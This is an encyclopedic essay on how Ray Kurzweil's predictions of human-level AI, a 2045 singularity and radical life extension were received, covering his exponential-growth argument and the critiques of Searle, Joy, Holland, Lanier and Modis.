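# How the public and experts have received predictions of superintelligence and immortality

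## What Kurzweil and others predicted

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor who has argued since 1990 that machines will match human intelligence within decades and then far surpass it. Since 1999 he has also argued that people will merge with these machines and stop dying of old age. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good had already written of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines in rapid succession. Later the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual word for the break in history that would follow. Much of the public response has been to Kurzweil, because he put dates on these ideas and defended them in bestsellers.

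Kurzweil's books drew praise, alarm and laughter, often from people with similar training. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, a *Fortune* profile (O'Keefe, 2007), describes all three reactions to much the same claims, from men who had built large technology companies. Bill Gates had invited Kurzweil to dinner twice and called him a "visionary thinker and futurist". Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had talked with him and then written a magazine cover story about nanotechnology running out of control. Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the software company Lotus, called Kurzweil's theory "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people".

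Human-level AI, which many now call AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks, though writers set different thresholds for it. Kurzweil's standard is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, require only that a system match or surpass people "across a range of different tasks". Superintelligence is a mind, usually a machine, that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Mind uploading is the proposed copying of a person's mind into a computer. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits, including death.

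### The inventor

Kurzweil grew up in Queens, New York, the son of Viennese Jews who had fled the Nazis. At 17 he appeared on national television with a computer he had built to compose music. After a degree at MIT he wrote the first program that could read printed text in any typeface. Following a chance conversation with a blind man on a plane, he used the program in a machine that reads aloud, for which he also invented a flatbed scanner and a text-to-speech synthesizer. His first customer, the musician Stevie Wonder, complained about electronic keyboards, so Kurzweil built one that sounded like a piano. He later developed commercial speech recognition.

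Kurzweil received the 1999 National Medal of Technology, the highest American honour for technology. *Ray Kurzweil*, Clason's short biography for the National Medals website, quotes the citation, which praises work that "enriched the lives of disabled persons and all Americans". Kurzweil won the $500,000 Lemelson-MIT Prize for inventors in 2001, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2009. Google made him a director of engineering in 2012.

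This record made him hard to dismiss. He had sold machines that read, spoke and took dictation, which counted as artificial intelligence at the time. He also credited his success to forecasting. When the main American association for AI research gathered its fellows in 2006, it invited him to explain why AI that could pass the Turing test was at most 25 years away. In the transcript by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he tells them that the key to success in invention is timing. Newspapers also took his inventions as evidence that he could forecast. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, from March 1999, the writer asked how seriously to take his predictions and answered "Very."

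Kurzweil's field is pattern recognition, but much of what he forecast belongs to neuroscience and the biology of ageing. He holds a bachelor's degree and many honorary doctorates. He also had a financial interest in his predictions. By 2007 he was selling food supplements through Ray & Terry's Longevity Products and, as O'Keefe reported, charging $25,000 a speech.

### The dates, book by book

*The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) was cautious about when a computer would pass the Turing test. In its chapter *Passing the Turing Test*, Kurzweil thought newspapers might report a disputed pass in the first decade of the new century. He expected a pass that no reasonable expert would question "sometime between 2020 and 2070", and added that he might be no more accurate than Turing, who had guessed 2000. He also drafted two imaginary news reports of the event. In one, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky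 celebrates and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of the field, admits defeat. In the other, which Kurzweil thought far more likely, Minsky finds fault with the method and Dreyfus dismisses the result as the usual hype. Kurzweil expected the argument to go on for decades after the first claims.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil replaced his fifty-year range with a single year, 2029, by which he expected machines to pass the Turing test routinely. The book also forecast that life expectancy would rise rapidly and that minds would survive as software with regular backups. *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004), written with the physician Terry Grossman, advised readers to look after their bodies so they might still be alive when the technology arrived. Kurzweil, whose father had died of heart disease at 58, was soon taking about 230 supplement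 pills a day.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the Singularity would arrive in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept that date and his earlier prediction of human-level AI by 2029, writing that "we have kept on schedule". The publisher's jacket text put superintelligence in the 2030s.

| Prediction | First date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| A computer passes the Turing test | In 1990: between 2020 and 2070 | Since 1999: by 2029 |
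| $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain | In 1999: about 2020 | In 2001: about 2023. In 2005: about 2020 |
| Nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, scan the brain from inside | In 2001: by about 2030 | In 2005: during the 2020s |
| Mind uploading | In 1999: the 2030s | In 2005: by 2040 |
| Medicine outruns ageing | In 1999: life expectancy over 100 by 2019 and 120 by 2029 | In 2026: around 2032 |
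| People merge with machines | In 1999: by 2099 | Since 2005: 2045 |

Kurzweil has kept his two main dates for 27 and 21 years, and the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported in September 2026 that he still stands by both. (O'Keefe's profile gives 2027 for machines surpassing people, but the books give 2029.) His medical dates have slipped. In his article *Reinventing humanity*, he expected society to feel the full effects of a genetic revolution by 2020, and he cited an estimate that preventing 90% of natural medical problems would let people live past 1,000. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that he now puts the turning point at about 2032. In an old column for *The Library Journal*, Kurzweil jokingly compared the futurist to a sorcerer who predicted that he would live forever and was never proven wrong, at least in his own lifetime.

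### The law of accelerating returns

Nearly all these dates come from one argument, which Kurzweil (2001) set out at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. It starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Each advance speeds up the next, so progress grows exponentially, while most people expect it to grow linearly.

The familiar example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil accepted that this would end by 2019 at the latest. Any single technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up until it looks exponential, and then levels off. But he counted chips as the fifth technology of computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each time one technology reached its limit, another had replaced it, and the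 successive S-curves together formed continuing exponential growth. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. Critics would object that whole systems level off as well as their parts. The chain is the weak point of the argument, because four past replacements are evidence for a fifth, but no mechanism guarantees that it will arrive on time.

He then plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century by how much speed $1,000 would buy. The doubling time had itself shrunk, from three years before 1950 to two years by the 1960s and one year by 2001. His simple model of this has two parts. If computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, then each grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate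 itself rises, and the result is what he called double exponential growth. The curve he fitted to the data was:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2000 the formula yields about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. For 2023 it yields about 10^16.

Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2023. The estimate is crude, but if computing power doubles every year, an error of a factor of ten moves the date by only 3.3 years. The date depends far more on whether the doubling continues.

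In lectures he made the point with the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA, which had a fifteen-year schedule. By his account, researchers had finished 1% after seven years, and critics called the goal impossible. At a steady pace they would have needed 700 years. But suppose the finished share doubles every year: 1%, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128. Seven doublings overshoot the target, and the project ends on time, with most of the work done in the last two years. (Kurzweil rounds the 128% to 100%.)

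The genome example shows how people misjudge exponential growth, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence. A genome has a known length, so "1% done" can be measured, whereas nobody knows the total for a mind. Kurzweil still told the same audience that humanity was near its own 1% moment.

Kurzweil said that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" for a machine to think. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. Researchers would scan it in ever finer detail, eventually with nanobots travelling through its capillaries, work out the method used in each region, and run those methods on faster machines. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, identified this as the main point of dispute with other commentators. Kurzweil holds that understanding of the brain grows exponentially along with the scanning data. If it grows more slowly,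 his route will not have produced a mind by the time the hardware is ready.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity rests on a further calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructed from his 2005 book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, each year's new machines would add 10^26 calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil considered this change profound enough to call the singularity.

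AI Impacts asked why the threshold should be a billion when one humanity's worth of new computing a year already sounds disruptive, and suggested that the date makes more sense as an upper bound. The pace is also a difficulty, because a billionfold gain between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s requires a doubling roughly every six months. In the 2024 book Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is a doubling about every 16 months, so by his own numbers the growth continued without accelerating.

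Kurzweil extends the law well beyond computers. He traces the same curve back through the evolution of life, and Fisher and Severini note that he ends by treating it as the purpose of the universe. They also found a forerunner in the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output. Adams later extended his law to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

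### Two predictions under one word

Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine meanings for "singularity", two of which matter most to how the predictions have been received. For Good and Vinge, the decisive event is the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, after which humans may be bystanders. Vinge thought that competition would drive people to build these machines whatever the risk, and that nobody could foresee what would happen once the machines took over the work of invention. For Kurzweil, the event is a merger in which humans themselves become the superintelligence. In 2001 he defined the singularity by speed, as technological change so rapid that it ruptures human history. By 2024 he defined it as people joining their brains to artificial neurons in the cloud and multiplying their intelligence millions of times.

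Readers who treat these predictions as one misjudge both, because the two depend on different advances. The prediction that machines will surpass people, and may be dangerous, depends on progress in computing, not on nanobots or a cure for ageing. The prediction that people will merge with machines and stop dying requires advances in medicine, neuroscience and molecular engineering, as well as machines that are friendly or controllable. If a biologist showed that nanobots cannot fit between brain cells, that would weaken the prediction of a merger but not the prediction of dangerous machines. Similarly, a computer that passed every exam would not show that anyone will live to 150.

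Joy is the clearest example of someone who accepted the power of the technology but drew the opposite moral. Kurzweil wrote that the two often appeared together as optimist and pessimist, and that he usually ended up defending Joy because other panellists denied that the technology was feasible. He rejected only Joy's proposal to give up the dangerous research. Kurzweil expected that superhuman machines would seem to ordinary people like "transcendent servants", and that civilisation would stay human because the machines would derive from human designs.

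The medical part of the promise of endless life is longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes, so that ageing no longer brings death closer. Gefen explains that, under Kurzweil's claim, people would still die from accidents, violence and infections, and they would not all look 25.

Uploading is supposed to deal with those remaining deaths, since a mind stored as data could be copied. Kurzweil himself raised the main philosophical objection. If someone scanned his brain while he slept and started up a second Ray with all his memories, the copy would insist that he was Ray, and friends would agree. But the original would still be lying in bed, and would not accept that he could now be disposed of. Replacing the brain a few cells at a time seems harmless at every step, yet it also ends with a new Ray running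 and the old one gone. Kurzweil did not settle the matter. He observed that the particles in everyone's body are constantly replaced anyway, and asked whether he was therefore always turning into somebody else.

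## First responses, 1965 to 2004

### Good, Moravec and Vinge

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out his idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, appeared in an annual volume for computer specialists. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", his term for a superintelligence, before the century ended. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

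Almost nobody argued with Good in print. Stanley Kubrick consulted him for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and its murderous computer, HAL, became far better known than Good's essay. Philosophers mostly ignored the idea, and David Chalmers was still complaining of academic neglect in 2010. Critics had little to check, because Good had no machine to show and gave no dated milestones.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, attracted more attention with *Mind Children* (1988), which presented intelligent robots as humanity's descendants. Moravec proposed giving robots two internal signals, one for success and one for trouble, and said he would call them "pleasure" and "pain". One reviewer pointed out that he then dropped the quotation marks and wrote as if the robot felt both. Philosophers later accused Kurzweil of the same shift from describing what a machine does to describing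 what it experiences.

In a 1993 paper on the singularity, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vernor Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. His early readers were largely programmers, science-fiction writers and transhumanists. In an exchange among them in the late 1990s, one commentator listed a singularity and self-destruction as separate possible futures. Vinge replied that his singularity, unfortunately, did not preclude the destruction of humanity. He also feared that weapons of mass destruction would become very widely available. Few people outside this circle had heard these warnings before 2000.

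### The chess forecast

Critics of later forecasts could point to a failed prediction from 1957. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He and his colleague Allen Newell also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value in the same period. In 1967 the best chess program played at the level of an ordinary club member. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

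Other AI research had disappointed people too. American Heritage recounted that by the 1970s nobody could make a computer understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old could. Researchers narrowed their aims to vision, robots that could move responsively, or "expert systems" that handled one subject, such as medical diagnosis. In 1989 the Pentagon dropped a project to build a self-driving truck for the battlefield.

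Believers could also cite Simon's chess forecast, since a computer did eventually win, though later than he had predicted. Kurzweil had predicted the computer's victory to within a year, and he offered this as a reason to trust his other dates. But chess was an unusually easy case for his method. Programs had played better as faster hardware let them search further ahead, so extrapolating hardware speed gave a reasonable date for the win, but nobody had a comparable trend to extrapolate for understanding a story.

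### The reviews of 1999

*The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Moravec's *Robot* and *When Things Start to Think* by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT came out within a few months of each other around the start of 1999. The coincidence prompted a symposium at Indiana University that March. In *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, the Los Angeles Times used HAL to introduce the books to its readers.

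The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote about this "curious coterie of books" in *Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity*. He thought serious readers would have had little reason to notice the books without their authors' highly respectable credentials and the reviews, often favourable, in serious publications. He was particularly struck that the New York Times reviewer questioned the books' views on consciousness but took their extraordinary technical claims at face value.

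That reviewer was Colin McGinn, a philosopher at Rutgers University. In his piece of 3 January, "Hello, HAL", he called Kurzweil's book "detailed, thoughtful, clearly explained and attractively written". Tech Monitor reported that the newspaper had judged it the best of the new books, but that McGinn faulted all three for relying on the Turing test. He regarded the test as a relic of behaviourism, the doctrine that to have a mind is to behave in certain ways. McGinn argued that a machine might act exactly like a person and nobody could tell whether it had any inner experience. If it had none, people who uploaded themselves would be letting their minds "evaporate into thin air".

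The mathematician John Casti (1999) was even more favourable in *Nature*. His article, *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, recommended both Kurzweil and Moravec, and said of the law of accelerating returns that "all empirical evidence currently available supports it completely". He added that if readers accepted the law, the replacement of humans as the leading intellectual force on Earth was imminent. These claims went well beyond Kurzweil's data, which showed that calculation was getting cheaper at a growing rate but did not directly show when machines would reason as people do. An article on Moravec in *Lingua Franca*, a magazine about academic life, was more careful. It treated the shortage of computing power as perhaps temporary and software as the harder obstacle. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov, but no computer could move the pieces from square to square as any child can.

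Two other reviewers, A. K. Dewdney and the science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer, disagreed sharply in a joint review about whether the book deserved serious argument. Dewdney suggested that it might be an unconscious satire on Western society's spiritual emptiness and that it also made "an attractive paperweight". He blamed the media for preferring such books to the real work going on in AI. Sawyer called it "quite a brilliant book", though one to read critically.

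The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reviewed the book in *Science* on 30 April. She found Kurzweil's history inaccurate and his philosophy flawed, and concluded that the mistakes inspired "little confidence in his imaginings about the future". The historical errors did not affect his hardware forecasts, which rested on trends in computer prices, but the philosophical errors were more serious. In another review, John Searle identified one concerning the Church–Turing thesis, which holds, roughly, that a very simple idealised computer can solve any problem that has an algorithmic solution. Kurzweil had stated it as the claim that algorithms can solve every problem a human being can solve. That version assumes what he needed to prove, that human intelligence is a kind of computation.

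In *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, Stephen Talbott (1999) asked why so many reviewers had taken the predictions seriously, which he thought would have been unthinkable two or three decades earlier. He guessed that daily use of computers had made people readier to believe. He also worried that the forecast might come true because people who thought of their minds as machines would gradually stop using the abilities that machines lack. By 2050, they would conclude that Kurzweil had been right.

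### Searle against Kurzweil

Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, published the most searching of these reviews, *I Married a Computer*, in The New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999. He assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil expected of them, then argued that this would not show that they had minds.

Searle's main argument was the Chinese Room, a thought experiment he first published in 1980. In it, Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with a program for answering questions written in Chinese. He looks up each string of symbols, follows the instructions and passes out another string. With a good enough program, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

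He then applied the argument to chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, scored them on what IBM claimed were about 8,000 factors, and worked backwards to the move that led to the best score. He argued that a man who had never heard of chess could win by following such rules with symbols that meant nothing to him. He concluded that Deep Blue was doing "nothing remotely like" the chess playing that Kasparov did.

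Searle argued that Kurzweil confused simulating a thing with duplicating it. According to Searle, brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes, much as stomachs cause digestion. A perfect computer model of a brain will not be conscious merely because it is accurate, just as a perfect model of a stomach will not digest a pizza. Searle thought the same objection applied to neural networks, because an ordinary symbol-shuffling computer can carry out any computation that a neural network can.

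Searle traced this to a deeper confusion about words. A mountain exists whatever anyone thinks of it, but a piece of paper is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one. He put machine intelligence in the same class as the dollar bill, because a pocket calculator is "intelligent" only in that people find its results useful. He saw no objection in principle to building an artificial brain from other chemistry, as engineers had built artificial hearts. But it would need the brain's power to cause consciousness, and nobody knew how the brain did that.

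Kurzweil replied to Searle in The New York Review of Books on 20 May. He complained that Searle had caricatured his argument by dwelling on faster computers and ignoring his main thesis, the plan to learn from the brain itself.

Kurzweil made two points against Searle's Chinese Room argument. First, he argued that a competent questioner would soon expose a room that understood nothing, so Searle could not assume both perfect answers and no understanding. Second, he argued that the man in the room is only one component, like a computer's central processor. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote, and in the same way the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make.

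He replied to the stomach example by saying that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest a pizza. He was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain, not a simulation or a duplicate. Doctors already used such replacements for parts of the brain to treat deafness and Parkinson's disease.

In his rejoinder, Searle argued that Kurzweil had to say which function he meant by "functionally equivalent". A calculator is functionally equivalent to a person at producing sums, Searle wrote, but not at producing the conscious thoughts that go with doing them. If Kurzweil meant outward behaviour, he was again describing only a simulation. If he meant causing consciousness, he still had to show that a program could do it. On the Chinese Room, Searle answered that the man fails to understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to what they mean, and neither does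 the whole system. He also listed the book's most startling claims, including immortality through regular backups, and pointed out that Kurzweil had disowned none of them.

Searle had the better argument about "functionally equivalent". The artificial stomach works because it contains acid and enzymes, or something that does their job, so it is a case of the duplication he already allowed. His answer about the whole system is weaker because it mostly repeats the intuition in dispute. Kurzweil's supporters think that meaning consists in a sufficiently rich pattern of symbols and their uses, so a large enough system could have it even though its parts do not. The underlying disagreement is about whether thinking resembles digestion, which a model does not actually carry out, or arithmetic, which it seems to. Searle denied that a machine does even arithmetic, because on his account it only flips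 voltages and people read the result as a sum.

McGinn had called Searle's Chinese Room argument "quite devastating". Moravec (1999) disagreed with both philosophers in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"*, replying that computer scientists found the argument absurd. He estimated that the man in the room would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce each second of intelligent conversation, and argued that the understanding would lie in the changing symbols on his huge stacks of paper. Searle told Kurzweil that such practicalities missed the point, since nobody had claimed that a man could really do it.

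In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, Moravec also tried to explain where inner experience comes from. He argued that people attribute thoughts and feelings to others, and that a machine able to do the same could attribute them to itself, which would give it an inner life. Anyone who sides with Searle will answer that a machine can label itself conscious without feeling anything. Moravec also accepted that if consciousness lies in a pattern that someone could read into matter, then under some extremely complicated reading it is present in the moving particles of a rock. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had found this incredible and abandoned the line of thought, but Moravec kept it, arguing that an idea is not false just because it is counterintuitive.

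No experiment could have settled the argument. Searle admitted that he could not prove that a computer was not conscious, just as he could not prove that a chair was not. Kurzweil held that subjective experience cannot be measured objectively.

Even if Searle was right, his argument does not weaken the prediction of superintelligence. A machine with no inner life could still outplay every grandmaster, take over scientific research or design a weapon. His argument is much more damaging to the promise of immortality. If running a program is not enough to make it conscious, people who upload themselves will die and leave behind software that talks as they did.

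### Joy's alarm

Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had earlier written some of the basic software of the Unix operating system. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* cover story in April 2000, was the first prominent warning from someone who believed the predictions. Joy traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a technology conference where both were speaking.

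Joy read Kurzweil's book before publication. It quoted a warning that people would drift into depending on machines until they could no longer switch them off. Joy saw some merit in the warning, then found on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics mainly because their products could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large industrial effort, so mostly only states can build them, whereas a designed germ or a self-copying machine might require only knowledge, which spreads. Joy concluded that humanity should give up the most dangerous lines of research, a policy he called relinquishment. Later that year, as Scientific American reported in *Artificial Intelligentsia*, he compared free access to such technology to letting everyone keep a nuclear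 weapon in the garage for when they have a bad day.

Kurzweil later said that Joy's essay had set off a firestorm. It made public worry about these machines harder to dismiss, because Joy was not a novelist whose warning could be treated as fiction. He had helped build the industry and was proposing limits on it. His case still rested on the same extrapolations as Kurzweil's, so anyone who doubted Kurzweil's forecasts had as much reason to doubt Joy's warnings. The exception was his worry about engineered germs, which did not depend on machines becoming intelligent.

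### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000 Hofstadter brought the main figures together at Stanford University to discuss the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Although the event fell on April Fools' Day, Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* who took part, later insisted on his blog, The Technium, that "the question was serious". The audience filled the hall and an overflow room with a video link. One listener, who wrote a report for The Integrity Papers, got up at 5 a.m. and drove 250 miles to attend.

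The Foresight Institute, in *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, listed Hofstadter and eight others:

- Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and Kelly
- Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher
- John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process modelled on natural selection
- John Koza, who had developed a related method called genetic programming
- Frank Drake, an astronomer who searched for signals from other civilisations

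Kurzweil and Moravec disagreed about timing. Kurzweil presented his exponential curves and expected engineers to copy the brain, while Moravec expected robots to improve through ordinary commerce, starting with warehouse vehicles and vacuum cleaners. Moravec estimated that the computers then available for robots had about the power of a guppy's brain. In the transcript published by organism.earth, he described four generations of household robots that would advance over thirty or forty years from the level of a lizard to the ability to reason.

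Holland thought even 2100 was too early. In *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, csy, a member of the technology site Slashdot who was in the audience, recorded his remark that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law". Holland's example was the board game Go, which he said faster computers alone would not master because it has so many more positions than chess. He added that thirty-year predictions had always failed except where a strong theory supported them, and that nobody had a strong theory of intelligence. He compared the field to fusion power, which had received billions of dollars over five decades without becoming practical.

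Holland's objection to the forecast was better than Searle's because it concerned what machines would be able to do. It could also be tested. Holland assumed that better theory had to come first, so a program that became capable without better theory would be evidence against his view.

Koza raised a related difficulty. One attendee remembered him estimating that evolving a program to match about one second of human brain activity took 10^15 operations, or months on ordinary computers. Kurzweil replied from his experience with speech recognition that once one machine has learned a skill, the software can be copied to every other machine at almost no cost. Kelly rejected the question's premise. He expected machines to fill many specialised niches, as calculators had, and did not expect any single machine to replace people.

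The other disagreement was about danger, with Joy on one side and Merkle and Moravec on the other. Joy put the chance of human extinction at between 30 and 50%, by one listener's account. Moravec answered that dynamite had also spread everywhere and that societies develop defences, much as living things evolved immune systems. He said that if someone released an engineered disease, perhaps a thousand times as many people would work to stop it. He also argued that the chance of halting the technology was "essentially zero", because each small improvement gave a company an advantage over its rivals. The claim about incentives is plausible, but it does not show that the outcome will be safe. The immune-system comparison is less reassuring than Moravec suggested, since many organisms die before a defence evolves.

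Merkle wanted research into whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders before anyone gave it up. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured, and Merkle said he was not sure. According to a commenter on csy's summary, the audience then gave its view by show of hands. About half thought nanotechnology favoured attack, and a third thought it favoured defence. When Merkle asked who wanted more study, over two thirds did.

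No speaker denied that intelligent machines were possible. Hofstadter acknowledged that he had deliberately invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain, though Searle would have been an obvious choice. The speakers' agreement is therefore not evidence of what scientists in general believed in 2000. An anonymous commenter on Slashdot complained that some of the speakers were millionaires who had only recently taken up the subject, and asked why nobody had consulted the many researchers in neural networks and machine learning who had chosen their careers in the hope of building intelligent machines within their lifetimes.

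Hofstadter was a doubter, though *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blog post about a later conference, counted him among the "less hostile" doubters. He took the predictions seriously enough to organise the debate, and he hoped they were wrong. More than two decades later, he changed his mind about how near such machines were.

### Lanier and the creed

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected to the beliefs behind the forecasts. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), which he published on the website Edge, he described himself as inside the computer revolution "but on the outside of its resplendent dogma". He called the believers "cybernetic totalists". By his account, they held that information is the best way to understand everything, that people are only patterns of information, and that computers will soon transform life itself. He understood the appeal of such a simple logic,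 but thought its followers lacked the habit of scientific scepticism.

Others had begun to treat the predictions as a cultural tradition. At a discussion that *Partisan Review* printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein answered Kurzweil by placing him in a long history of such visions. The book had reminded him of a story he read as a child, probably by Isaac Asimov, about a computer that teaches itself for centuries. A forecast can resemble religion or science fiction and still be true, however. Lanier also had a technical argument.

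Lanier pointed out that software comes in layers that change at very different speeds. Applications change quickly, but the operating system beneath them changes slowly, and the slow layers usually determine what the whole system can do. He expected the slow layers to hold everything back, though he wrote that some of his colleagues thought it was enough to find one layer capable of rapid change and wait for Moore's law to improve it. In his experience, software grew larger and more fragile as the hardware improved, which is roughly what Holland had told the audience at Stanford.

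Lanier worried more about what people would do to themselves in anticipation of clever robots than about the robots. If a judge in a Turing test cannot tell the machine from the person, the machine may have become more intelligent, or the judge may have lowered his standards. Lanier thought people were already lowering their standards by adjusting their behaviour to suit crude programs and then crediting the programs with understanding them.

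## Scientists' objections to The Singularity Is Near, 2005 to 2012

*The Singularity Is Near* gave scientists more to check than Kurzweil's earlier books had. Its roughly 650 pages included fitted curves, an estimate of the brain's complexity and a date for the Singularity. Over the next seven years, a physicist, a biologist, a computer scientist and a co-founder of Microsoft disputed different steps of the argument. Kurzweil answered several of them in print, often complaining that they had misread his book or not read it.

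### The S-curve objection

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, had an unusual reason to object because he had collected the data that Kurzweil's first chapter uses to plot the great milestones of history from the Big Bang to the internet. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) accused Kurzweil of "para-science" and admitted that he had stopped reading the book around page 150.

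His central claim was that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Growth follows the logistic function, the standard mathematical form of the S-curve, which Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, wrote as:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. The rate of growth depends on how much has grown and how much room remains. Early on there is plenty of room, so the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 1% too high. At 13% it is 15% too high, and at the halfway point it is double the true value. Modis thought most people would see the difference by the 13% mark, when the ceiling is only seven or eight times the current level.

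Modis then tried to show that Kurzweil's trends were already near their ceilings. Kurzweil had written that many of them were approaching a "knee", where the curve seems to shoot upwards. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no knee, because changing the vertical scale can move the apparent bend anywhere. Kevin Kelly had also criticised the reasoning about exponential growth in "The Singularity Is Always Near". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that he meant something like the horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, rather than a point of infinity.

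Modis kept the word "knee" but used it for the moment when a trend starts to have a serious effect on society. He looked for that moment in American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip. In 2006 he placed it between 3% and 28% of the trend's ceiling, and in 2012 between 7% and 13%. He concluded that any trend at its knee would grow by less than a factor of 100 before it stopped. Even if supercomputers kept improving until 2045, he expected them to level off below 10^25 operations per second, whereas Kurzweil forecast 10^50 and beyond.

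In a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, Kurzweil said he had made the same point about S-curves in five sections of his book. He argued that each computing technology levels off and another takes over, so the measure to watch is calculations per second per dollar, whose growth had not slowed. He calculated from the physics of computation that improvement by a factor of trillions was still possible. Modis had also cited economic output, car accidents and AIDS cases, which Kurzweil dismissed as irrelevant because they are not information technologies. That was fair about car accidents but less so about economic output, because Kurzweil had plotted American GDP as an exponential in his own book. Modis found that an S-curve fitted the GDP figures about three times better.

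Modis had a better answer to the argument about successive technologies. A chain of S-curves can itself form one large S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, each following the last much as transistors followed vacuum tubes, until none were left to find. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, but the elements are a real example of such a chain ending.

However, the example does not show when computing will level off. Vernor Vinge, whose comments appeared beside Kurzweil's, wrote that the critical question was how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. A ceiling above that level would not prevent superhuman intelligence. Modis could not locate the ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve looks much the same whatever its final height. For example, he predicted a population ceiling of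 9 billion from twentieth-century data, but data for the past 2,000 years gave him a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as high. He called forecasts that far ahead more like fiction than science.

His forecasts of internet use were too low. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) declared the boom years over, with use slowing at 68% of the population in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% elsewhere. He expected the rest of the world to wait a couple of decades for significant growth, but use there had more than doubled to 18% by the time of his 2012 chapter. In that chapter he put the ceiling at 72% for the United States, which he said had already reached it, about 67% for the European Union, and 33% for the rest of the world within ten years. Weighted by population, those ceilings come to a little under 40% of humanity. Future Timeline, a forecasting website that cites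 United Nations figures, reports that world use reached 50% in 2018. American use also rose well past 72%. Kurzweil had already objected, correctly, that the number of users was the wrong measure, since the number of people doing anything must level off.

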